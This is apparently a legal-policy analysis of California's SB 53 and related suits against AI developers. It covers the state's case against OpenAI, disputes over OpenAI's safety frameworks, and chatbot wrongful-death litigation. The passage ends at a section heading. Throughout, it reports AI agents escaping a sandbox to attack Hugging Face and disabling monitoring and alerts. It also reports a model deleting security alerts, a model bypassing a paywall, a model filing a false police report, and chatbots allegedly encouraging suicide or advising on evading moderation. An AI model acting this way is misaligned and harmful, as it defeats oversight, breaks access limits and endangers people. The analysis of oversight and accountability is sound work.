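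California sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The cover of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances as legal bases, but not SB 53. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) also describes the case as one about consumer protection and public nuisance.

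Neither law requires anything like 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight when it didn't. If that is true, the assurances could be misleading however much the agents stole. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

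The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices, so plaintiffs can often use it to enforce other laws, and the state could still treat a breach of SB 53 as one of those practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies," which sounds a little like a breach of SB 53's separate requirement that a large developer follow its published framework. But if the state can win by proving ordinary deception, it has little reason to argue about what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means.

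The laws also set different penalties, up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 and up to $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law. The total under the Unfair Competition Law could still be larger, because it depends on what a court counts as one violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents during testing, the maximum would be about $200,000. The maximum would rise to $2.5 billion if the court instead counted each customer who saw a misleading promise about safety and there were a million such customers.

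California also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). SB 53's penalty section provides for neither remedy. The lawsuit might therefore do more to change how OpenAI tests its models than a late incident report would have.

The complaint does address one issue that matters under SB 53, which requires a catastrophic risk to be foreseeable. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. If a court agreed, OpenAI would find it harder to leave similar attacks out of its assessments.

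It is somewhat awkward for the state to argue in court that these experiments threaten critical infrastructure after its emergency office decided that the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold. The positions can be reconciled because a danger can be serious enough to be a public nuisance without meeting every condition in the deception category. But the more persuasive the Attorney General is about the danger, the harder it is to say that the breach didn't demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

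Another of the state's allegations may fit the deception category better than the breach does. Boone reports that in early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If they did this by deception and during ordinary work, OpenAI couldn't rely on the exclusion for evaluations. The state would then only have to prove that the behavior demonstrated increased catastrophic risk.

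According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI also promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office. The independent report counts in OpenAI's favor, but the limits OpenAI placed on the investigators weaken it as an answer to the claim that its safeguards were inadequate.

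### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their AI systems got into outside organizations' systems without permission. Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Meta, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including Anthropic's Claude getting past a paywall to reach Georgia vote-count data and an Anthropic model sending the Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder.

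These incidents are even further from SB 53's thresholds than the Hugging Face breach. Getting past a paywall is unlikely to hurt anyone. The false police report is more worrying because its consequences depended on how the police responded. If officers had believed it and injured an innocent person during an arrest, the loss-of-control category might have applied, and Anthropic might have had 15 days to report the incident.

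## Developers as the first interpreters: the disputes over OpenAI's framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to set its own danger thresholds in a framework, long before any incident like the one that led to the reporting dispute over Hugging Face. The developer therefore has to decide what "materially contribute" and "no meaningful human oversight" mean in practice before any judge does, and the Attorney General can hold it to that interpretation. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" because companies design their own safety practices and the government checks them. They list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it puts the law into effect.

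### How the companies' thresholds compare with the statute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains when the company thinks a model needs stronger safeguards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026, and OpenAI has designated that document as the framework SB 53 requires.

| | SB 53 | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss | "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" | "thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars" |
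| Baseline for biological and chemical weapons | Public information, not counting foundation models | Mainly the tools of 2021 | The tools of 2021 |
| Autonomy | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," for cyberattacks and four crimes | "autonomous conduct," for the four crimes only | "without being directed by a human" |

The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for harm than California's statute does. An attack that killed 500 people would reach about ten times the statute's casualty threshold but still fall short of what OpenAI calls "severe harm." OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms.

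In the newer document, OpenAI uses the statute's phrase "materially contribute" but leaves out serious injuries. A gas release that killed ten people and blinded 200 would meet the statute's test but not OpenAI's version. The omission may have no legal effect, because OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including" and elsewhere refers to catastrophic risks as California defines them.

A model reaches the middle of OpenAI's three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons when it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the novice to make a known weapon. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't excuse a new model by pointing to a rival's chatbot. This is consistent with SB 53, which doesn't count foundation models as public sources.

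But "counterfactual" and "enables" are stricter than "contribute." A model that saves an experienced chemist four months of work on a nerve agent may contribute materially, but it has no obvious place in OpenAI's tiers. Tier 1 mentions "minor uplift" and lower barriers for experts. The middle tier covers only help for novices, and Tier 3 begins only when a model can help an expert develop a dangerous *novel* threat or can make a biological threat without human intervention.

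A model in OpenAI's lowest tier for hacking may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods. If that help also counts as material under SB 53, such a model could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the statute covers attacks a model carries out, not technical advice.

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new." An attack counts as new if frontier AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. A weapon that a government laboratory could always have made is therefore net new once AI lets an amateur make it. A competitor's model doesn't change whether OpenAI considers its own model dangerous, but OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to announce the change, judge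 that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

OpenAI's newer framework seems broader than SB 53 on autonomy. A model that moves money while an employee watches, ready to stop it, is acting autonomously but under oversight. For cyberattacks, the framework has no such condition and includes the risk of "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors." An attack in which a gang approves every command probably falls outside SB 53's human-oversight clause, but OpenAI's framework covers the risk of helping the gang. Because the law requires OpenAI to follow its framework, the company may have partly closed a gap in the law.

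Anthropic's CB-1 threshold uses the phrase "meaningfully help," which is close to OpenAI's middle tier but lacks the word "counterfactual." Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments separate from its voluntary ones, according to Gallagher's article for the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework instead of relying on its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document "significantly thinner," with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

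Google's framework has its own materiality standard. Gallagher reports that Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." In February 2026 an upgraded version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. A score almost three times as high looks like a material increase, though a reasoning test doesn't measure danger directly. Google, which wrote the standard, was also the first to decide whether the upgrade met it. It first said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and then added that it had done further safety tests.

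### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious security flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but couldn't rule it out.

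The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment (roughly, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at that level. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI skipped these safeguards and so broke a promise that SB 53 makes binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

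OpenAI had already responded in the system card, where it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It defines long-range autonomy as a model's ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a human directing it. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in indirect tests and that the company's internal experts agreed.

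The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk, not the one listing the safeguards. OpenAI essentially argues that a safeguard is unnecessary when the risk it addresses is absent. By the same reasoning, a building worker who sees no falling bricks could ignore a sign that requires helmets "because of falling bricks", but most site managers would still expect him to wear one.

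Another passage of the framework weakens OpenAI's case. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims the company can make in a report on its safeguards against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should have written the report and argued in it that the model lacked autonomy. A separate table supports OpenAI a little, because it lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy itself.

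Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous. According to Gallagher, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same view. The text seems to favor the Midas Project. OpenAI wrote the wording it now finds unclear, and courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, though a safety framework isn't a contract.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company would need some basis for saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admits in the system card that it has no robust test for this. The evidence it published is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI thought its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." In one exercise, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log and used it to delete the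 alerts. But it failed every challenge in a multi-stage attack test by Irregular, a security company.

OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed as a precaution that it did. It also couldn't reliably measure the model's long-range autonomy, but it concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that the model lacked this capability. Assuming that the model had both would have been more cautious.

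OpenAI also conceded that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring wasn't adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If a court decided that the requirement was unconditional, OpenAI's main remaining argument might be that its internal use wasn't "large-scale." Sincerely misreading the requirement wouldn't clearly excuse OpenAI, because SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on false statements, not to the duty to follow the framework.

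The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. The disputed part of the framework describes nearly the same danger, a model that bypasses "sandboxing or monitoring services." The breach is a good reason not to make a safeguard depend on a trait the company can't yet measure, though it involved newer models and so doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

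### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September complaint concerned the newer framework. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It assigned none of them a risk tier, and their system cards had no sections matching the framework's four categories: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The group was most concerned about loss of control.

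OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

For hacking and weapons, the missing tiers are mostly just missing labels, because OpenAI copied the main thresholds of the Preparedness Framework into the newer framework almost word for word. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which has the same definition as Tier 3, so anyone who compared the two documents could work out the tier. OpenAI could hardly have assigned a tier for harmful manipulation, because its framework doesn't set out any.

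The designation also shows how OpenAI's idea of autonomy differs from California's. OpenAI explained that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step." That is a weaker condition than "no meaningful human oversight." The spies who used Claude in 2025 didn't guide each step either, but they approved the major ones. A Critical designation therefore doesn't establish that a model will attack without supervision, though it would make it hard for OpenAI to call the risk immaterial.

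Loss of control is a more serious omission, because the Preparedness Framework has no category of that name. The tiers in the newer framework depend partly on whether a model can escape detection by people or programs monitoring its written reasoning. U.S. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on September 9 that he was concerned about reports that Astra was harder to audit and more prone to deception than earlier models. Publishing Astra's tier, with reasons, would have addressed much of that concern.

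OpenAI's best defense is the qualified wording of its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework commits the company to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory." OpenAI never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model.

However, OpenAI also wrote, without those qualifications, that it currently estimates how likely and how severe harm from loss of control would be. It promised to document the results of its risk assessments in the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. So either it made such an estimate for Astra and should have documented the result, or it made none and its description of its own practice was wrong. OpenAI might rebut this by showing that it published the substance of the estimate under another heading, such as tests for deception.

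A court would then have to decide whether those tests actually assessed the danger of a model evading control, which is one of the statute's categories of catastrophic risk. SB 53 itself requires a large developer to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model, so the words "where appropriate" in a developer's framework may not excuse it from doing so.

Neither complaint appears to have led to a court case under SB 53, and the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws. OpenAI may also revise the documents before a court considers them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its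 safeguards.

### Enforcing a promise without proving harm

To win either dispute, the state would have to prove what OpenAI promised and what the company did. The state wouldn't need a victim, an uplift trial or a list of what attackers could have found online. A broken promise is therefore much easier to prove than a material contribution to a disaster, and the state can act before anyone is hurt.

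But such a case can't establish whether the company promised enough. If a developer set its threshold at a million deaths and followed its framework, it would have kept its word. The state would have to argue that the framework was unlawful because it didn't deal with catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and a court would then have to decide what "materially contribute" means. The Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of casualties, so it would be open to this challenge if OpenAI relied on it alone.

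The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a company that promises only to do what is "appropriate" is much harder to catch breaking its promise. The Midas Project could bring its February complaint because OpenAI had put a specific requirement in a table. Departures from numerical limits are even easier to see. According to Gallagher, Elon Musk's company xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9 percent, on the grounds that the rule didn't apply to a coding model.

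Precise promises can distort a company's judgment too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because admitting them could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors kept going. But he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

The fines are too small to balance these incentives. Even if a court counted a separate violation for each of the three models in each of the three categories that have tiers, the maximum penalty would be $9 million, about a thousandth of one percent of the $730 billion valuation Gallagher gives for OpenAI. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

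Gallagher wants independent experts to write the standards, much as an outside board writes accounting rules for American companies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength. His argument is persuasive for tests and safeguards, which may be out of date within months. It is much weaker for the size of the harm, because legislators have already chosen thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and no advance in AI requires a company to replace them with its own.

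## Chatbot death lawsuits and the proof of causation

Families who sue over deaths they blame on chatbots have to prove that a model hurt someone, which nobody had to do in the disputes over OpenAI's framework. Their suits concern one death or a few, not a catastrophe, but in them plaintiffs are asking courts to decide whether a model's output caused harm that a person carried out. By September 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm to consumers, including 30 new ones about a single school shooting, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). No American court appears to have found, after hearing the evidence, that a chatbot caused a death.

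### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play fictional people, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, quit his school basketball team and believed that a character based on *Game of Thrones* was real. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. He found it five days later and asked the character what it would think if he could "come home" right now. The chatbot's reply encouraged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

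This account comes from Garcia's complaint. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), the judge treated it as true because the companies had asked her to dismiss the case before the evidence was tested. They mainly argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app wasn't a product. The judge wasn't prepared to call the words speech at that stage. She let Garcia sue over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its humanlike mannerisms, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. She also held that the company had a legal duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

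The judge came closest to discussing causation when she wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects." She was deciding whether the app counted as a product, and nobody had proved the defects yet, so this was not a finding of but-for causation. For the claim that the company should have warned parents, it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

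At trial, Sewell's mother would have needed evidence of causation. It would have helped her that his parents confiscated his phone, since this shows they acted when they saw a problem. The defense could have pointed to his therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media, without knowing about the app. A jury will probably never weigh these facts, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle.

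### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT worked to displace Adam's family as his source of support, then discussed suicide with him in growing detail. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked the pattern of his decline but never interrupted it.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of Adam's chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible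 for teenager's death*.

Two parts of this defense are hard to reconcile. If ChatGPT responded to signs of a crisis more than 100 times, OpenAI will have trouble calling this kind of use unforeseeable. The misuse argument may also be weaker than it seems, because in California a victim's own fault usually reduces the damages instead of defeating the claim, and a manufacturer is normally responsible for misuse it could have foreseen.

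No judge appears to have ruled on causation in the case. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused arguments over whether the complaints were legally sufficient. By August the coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Coordination helps with shared questions, such as what OpenAI knew about its model, but much less with causation, because each family has to prove what happened to one person.

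### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) puts the number of injured at 27. Even if every injury was serious, the total of 35 is below SB 53's casualty threshold, and ordinary guns aren't on its list of weapons.

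OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Its employees debated whether to call the police and decided not to, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 that cites earlier Wall Street Journal reporting. She evidently kept using ChatGPT, because the two sides disagree about what it told her that fall. Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on printing a gun.

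The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding the shooter, and British Columbia has also sued. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. In a less redacted filing that became public on December 7, OpenAI argued that it has no "special duty to warn" like a psychotherapist's, according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The Supreme Court of California imposed that duty on therapists in *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case about a patient who killed a woman after telling his psychologist that he planned to. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

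The plaintiffs make two causal claims. The first is that ChatGPT's answers helped or encouraged the shooter. The second, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) describes it, is that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. Most obviously, it might have done this by calling the police, but whether a call would have worked depends on a series of guesses. Suppose there was a 70 percent chance that the police would have visited the shooter, a 60 percent chance that they would then have removed any guns, and an 80 percent chance that she couldn't have replaced them. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that a call would have prevented the shooting is only about 34 percent.

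SB 53 mostly covers the first kind of story. A catastrophic risk has to come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its model, and failing to call the police isn't clearly any of these. A state lawyer could argue that monitoring is part of deployment, but connecting a disaster to a model's answers is much easier.

OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow suing over the same attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If OpenAI won on duty or free speech, the courts might never rule on causation.

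Two courts could also disagree about the same deaths. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in state court, and his is suing in federal court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case, partly because the alleged harms differ (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). One jury could therefore find that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the killing, while another finds that Soelberg's delusions would have led to it anyway.

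### AB 316 and the machine that acted alone

California's AB 316 bars defendants in such cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. Assemblymember Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, connected it to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)).

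The law bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remain. Suppose a hospital's model cancels 40 patients' prescriptions overnight and the patients die. The hospital can't argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously, but it can still argue that a pharmacist ignored the alerts or that the patients died of something else.

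The hospital can also argue that no careful hospital would have foreseen the cancellations, which comes close to the forbidden defense. A judge would have to separate "the model did it, so we aren't responsible" from "nobody could have expected a model to do this." These arguments differ only slightly, and a good lawyer will probably make many arguments that are hard to place on one side or the other.

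AB 316 probably won't change much in the chatbot death suits, because OpenAI mostly blames the user rather than the model. It would matter far more in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where no user asked for the attack.

AB 316 bars developers from using a model's autonomy as an excuse, while SB 53's human-oversight clause makes autonomy a condition of coverage for cyberattacks and certain crimes. Still, a developer is better off under both laws if a human was in charge. If a gang supervised a model's attack on a hospital, the developer could consistently tell the state that the attack falls outside the clause and tell a jury that the gang caused the deaths. If the model acted alone, the developer could make neither argument.

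The only crimes SB 53 lists are murder, assault, extortion and theft. It omits the crimes that matter most in suicide cases. When lawyers for seven plaintiffs asked the court to coordinate their suits against OpenAI, they cited California's laws on involuntary manslaughter and on encouraging suicide. A chatbot that encouraged 60 vulnerable people to take their own lives would therefore probably fall outside the clause, even if 60 separate conversations counted as a "single incident."

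### Who holds the logs

Chat logs are the best evidence of what a model contributed, and the company being sued usually holds the full set. OpenAI wanted to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations from the public, citing privacy, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits when companies may disclose users' messages. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected blanket secrecy on December 3. She noted, IT之家 reports, that neither the Canadian police nor British Columbia's government had asked for it.

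The judge allowed narrow redactions, including for tactical advice and guidance on making weapons or explosives (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). The plaintiffs themselves had requested these redactions, and they are sensible. But after a chemical attack, similar redactions would hide the passages that show whether the model's help was material. Only a judge and a few experts could read those passages, and everyone else would have to rely on their account.

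Even with complete logs, the parties can disagree about how to interpret them. OpenAI accuses the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs of quoting selectively, but its own totals are also selective, since a count of 1,800 refusals doesn't show how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered. Few people would be impressed by the refusals if ChatGPT had answered even one such request. The refusals could also help the plaintiffs, because they suggest that OpenAI's systems had repeatedly detected the danger.

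Investigators of a mass-casualty attack could get a search warrant within days, whereas these families have to wait for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. But a warrant can't recover a conversation that no longer exists, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep users' chats. A weapon might take a year to build. If the attacker got the crucial answer in the first month and deleted it, the company may have no copy by the time of the attack. It would then have to decide whether to file an incident report without knowing what the conversation contained.

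### What the person would have done anyway

Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's strongest evidence that he might have died without ChatGPT. But his parents could reply that he had lived with those thoughts for years and died only after he began confiding in a chatbot. The timing doesn't prove them right, since a crisis can worsen for many reasons and might itself lead someone to talk to a chatbot more. A jury would have to look at his medical history, his messages to friends and how he changed from month to month.

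Injury law generally holds defendants responsible for the full harm they cause, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, so a driver who hits someone with brittle bones pays for every fracture. Cases are harder when the person would probably have died anyway. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, cites the substantial-factor test from *Mitchell* and a 1992 medical case, *Bromme v. Pavitt*. In *Bromme*, a California appeals court required proof that a patient would probably have survived with proper care. By analogy, if someone had a 60 percent chance of dying by suicide without a chatbot and a 90 percent chance with one, the family could lose despite the large increase in risk.

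Nobody can measure those percentages well. An uplift trial can count how many novices finish a laboratory task, but no ethical researcher would randomly assign suicidal teenagers to a dangerous chatbot. Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people is unreliable, because lonely people may use chatbots more. The formula for the probability of causation therefore helps little in these suits.

In a mass-casualty investigation, the main uncertainty would usually be whether the attacker could have acted without the model, since someone who asks for help with a nerve agent normally already wants to hurt people. The dispute in the suicide cases is about whether people would have wanted to carry out the act, because they could generally have done so without a model. Ability is easier to study, since investigators could examine the attacker's training, notebooks and failed batches, and ask chemists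 whether he would have solved the problem without the model's answer.

SB 53's weapons category requires "expert-level assistance," so it covers only help with the means of an attack. If a chatbot persuaded an experienced chemist to carry out an attack that killed hundreds of people, but gave no technical help, the attack would probably fall outside that category, even if the chatbot was the main reason those people died.

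### Running the conversation again

When logs are missing, putting the attacker's questions to the model again, as a reporter did after the Las Vegas explosion, provides only weak evidence of how it originally answered. Chatbot responses are partly random, and companies update their models and filters without keeping the old versions publicly available. An answer can also depend on everything earlier in the conversation and on anything the chatbot has stored about the user.

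A better test would use the original model, with its original settings and filters, and repeat the conversation many times. Suppose the model refuses a dangerous request 99.5 percent of the time. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal and may conclude that the model is safe. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who asks 200 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer, and one who asks 1,800 times is almost certain to get one.

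The same method could help even when the logs are complete. Logs record what the model did, but a family that alleges a design defect also has to show that a better design would have behaved differently. Experts could replay the conversation with stronger safeguards and count how often the harmful answer disappears. This works well for a single request for weapon instructions but badly for months of intimate conversation, because the person would have replied differently to different answers. After the first few changed answers, the experts would be inventing both sides of the conversation.

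Usually only the developer can run such tests, because no one else has the old model. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep old models. After a mass-casualty attack, investigators would want an order requiring the developer to preserve the exact version the attacker used, along with its hidden instructions and filters, before an update replaced them.

### Other tools, and models without logs

Van Rootselaar wrote in 2025 that she disliked the new version of ChatGPT and would switch to other AI tools. OpenAI says that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. This could be a good defense, because another company's chatbot may have had more influence in the final months. But the number of messages is a poor measure of influence. One useful answer in October could matter more than 1,000 idle conversations in January, and she could still use advice she had received before she cut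 back.

To divide the blame, a court would need every company's logs, her internet searches, and what people told her. AB 316 lets each defendant blame the others. OpenAI could also argue, as it did after Las Vegas, that some of the information was already public.

Suppliers may also share responsibility. The judge in *Garcia* allowed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies by supplying computing power that the app allegedly couldn't have existed without. She distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had allegedly tailored its services to one customer. Garcia also had to allege that Google actually knew the app was defective, and the judge thought Google's internal research on similar models made that knowledge plausible.

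These problems would be worse after a mass-casualty attack. A careful attacker might ask one model about chemistry, another about ventilation and a third about delivery schedules, so that no company sees a plan. Under SB 53, each developer would decide from its own logs whether it had something to report. Each could honestly find only harmless questions, and only the police, with all three sets of logs, could tell what the models had contributed together.

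If the attacker downloads a model's weights and runs the model on his own computer, the developer has no logs. Investigators would have to rely on whatever he left on the machine. If he destroyed the machine, they might show that he had a copy of the model but not that he asked it anything useful. A victim's lawyer would then face the problem from *Wilsher*, with several possible causes and no proof of which one did the harm.

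Public weights make part of the investigation easier because anyone can obtain the same version of the model and test it for years, without the developer's permission, to see whether its mistakes match flaws in the attacker's chemical. But the attacker may have first retrained the model or removed its safeguards, so the public copy may differ from the one he used. The developer could then argue that the retraining supplied the dangerous knowledge, which would be hard to disprove without the attacker's modified copy.

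## Other ways to draw the line: New York, Illinois, Congress and the European Union

Legislators can choose what anyone has to prove, and New York, Congress and the European Union have all tried wording that differs from California's. Applying each version to the same hypothetical attack shows how the differences affect the outcome.

Suppose a man directs a frontier model to attack a payments company. The model writes and runs the malicious code, and he approves each step. The attack destroys records that cost $400 million to rebuild, but nobody gets hurt. He couldn't have written the code himself, and nothing like it is available online.

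The model clearly contributed materially to this attack, but SB 53 does not cover it because the loss is less than half of the $1 billion threshold and the man supervised the model. Legislators would have to change both rules for the law to cover it.

### New York's first version

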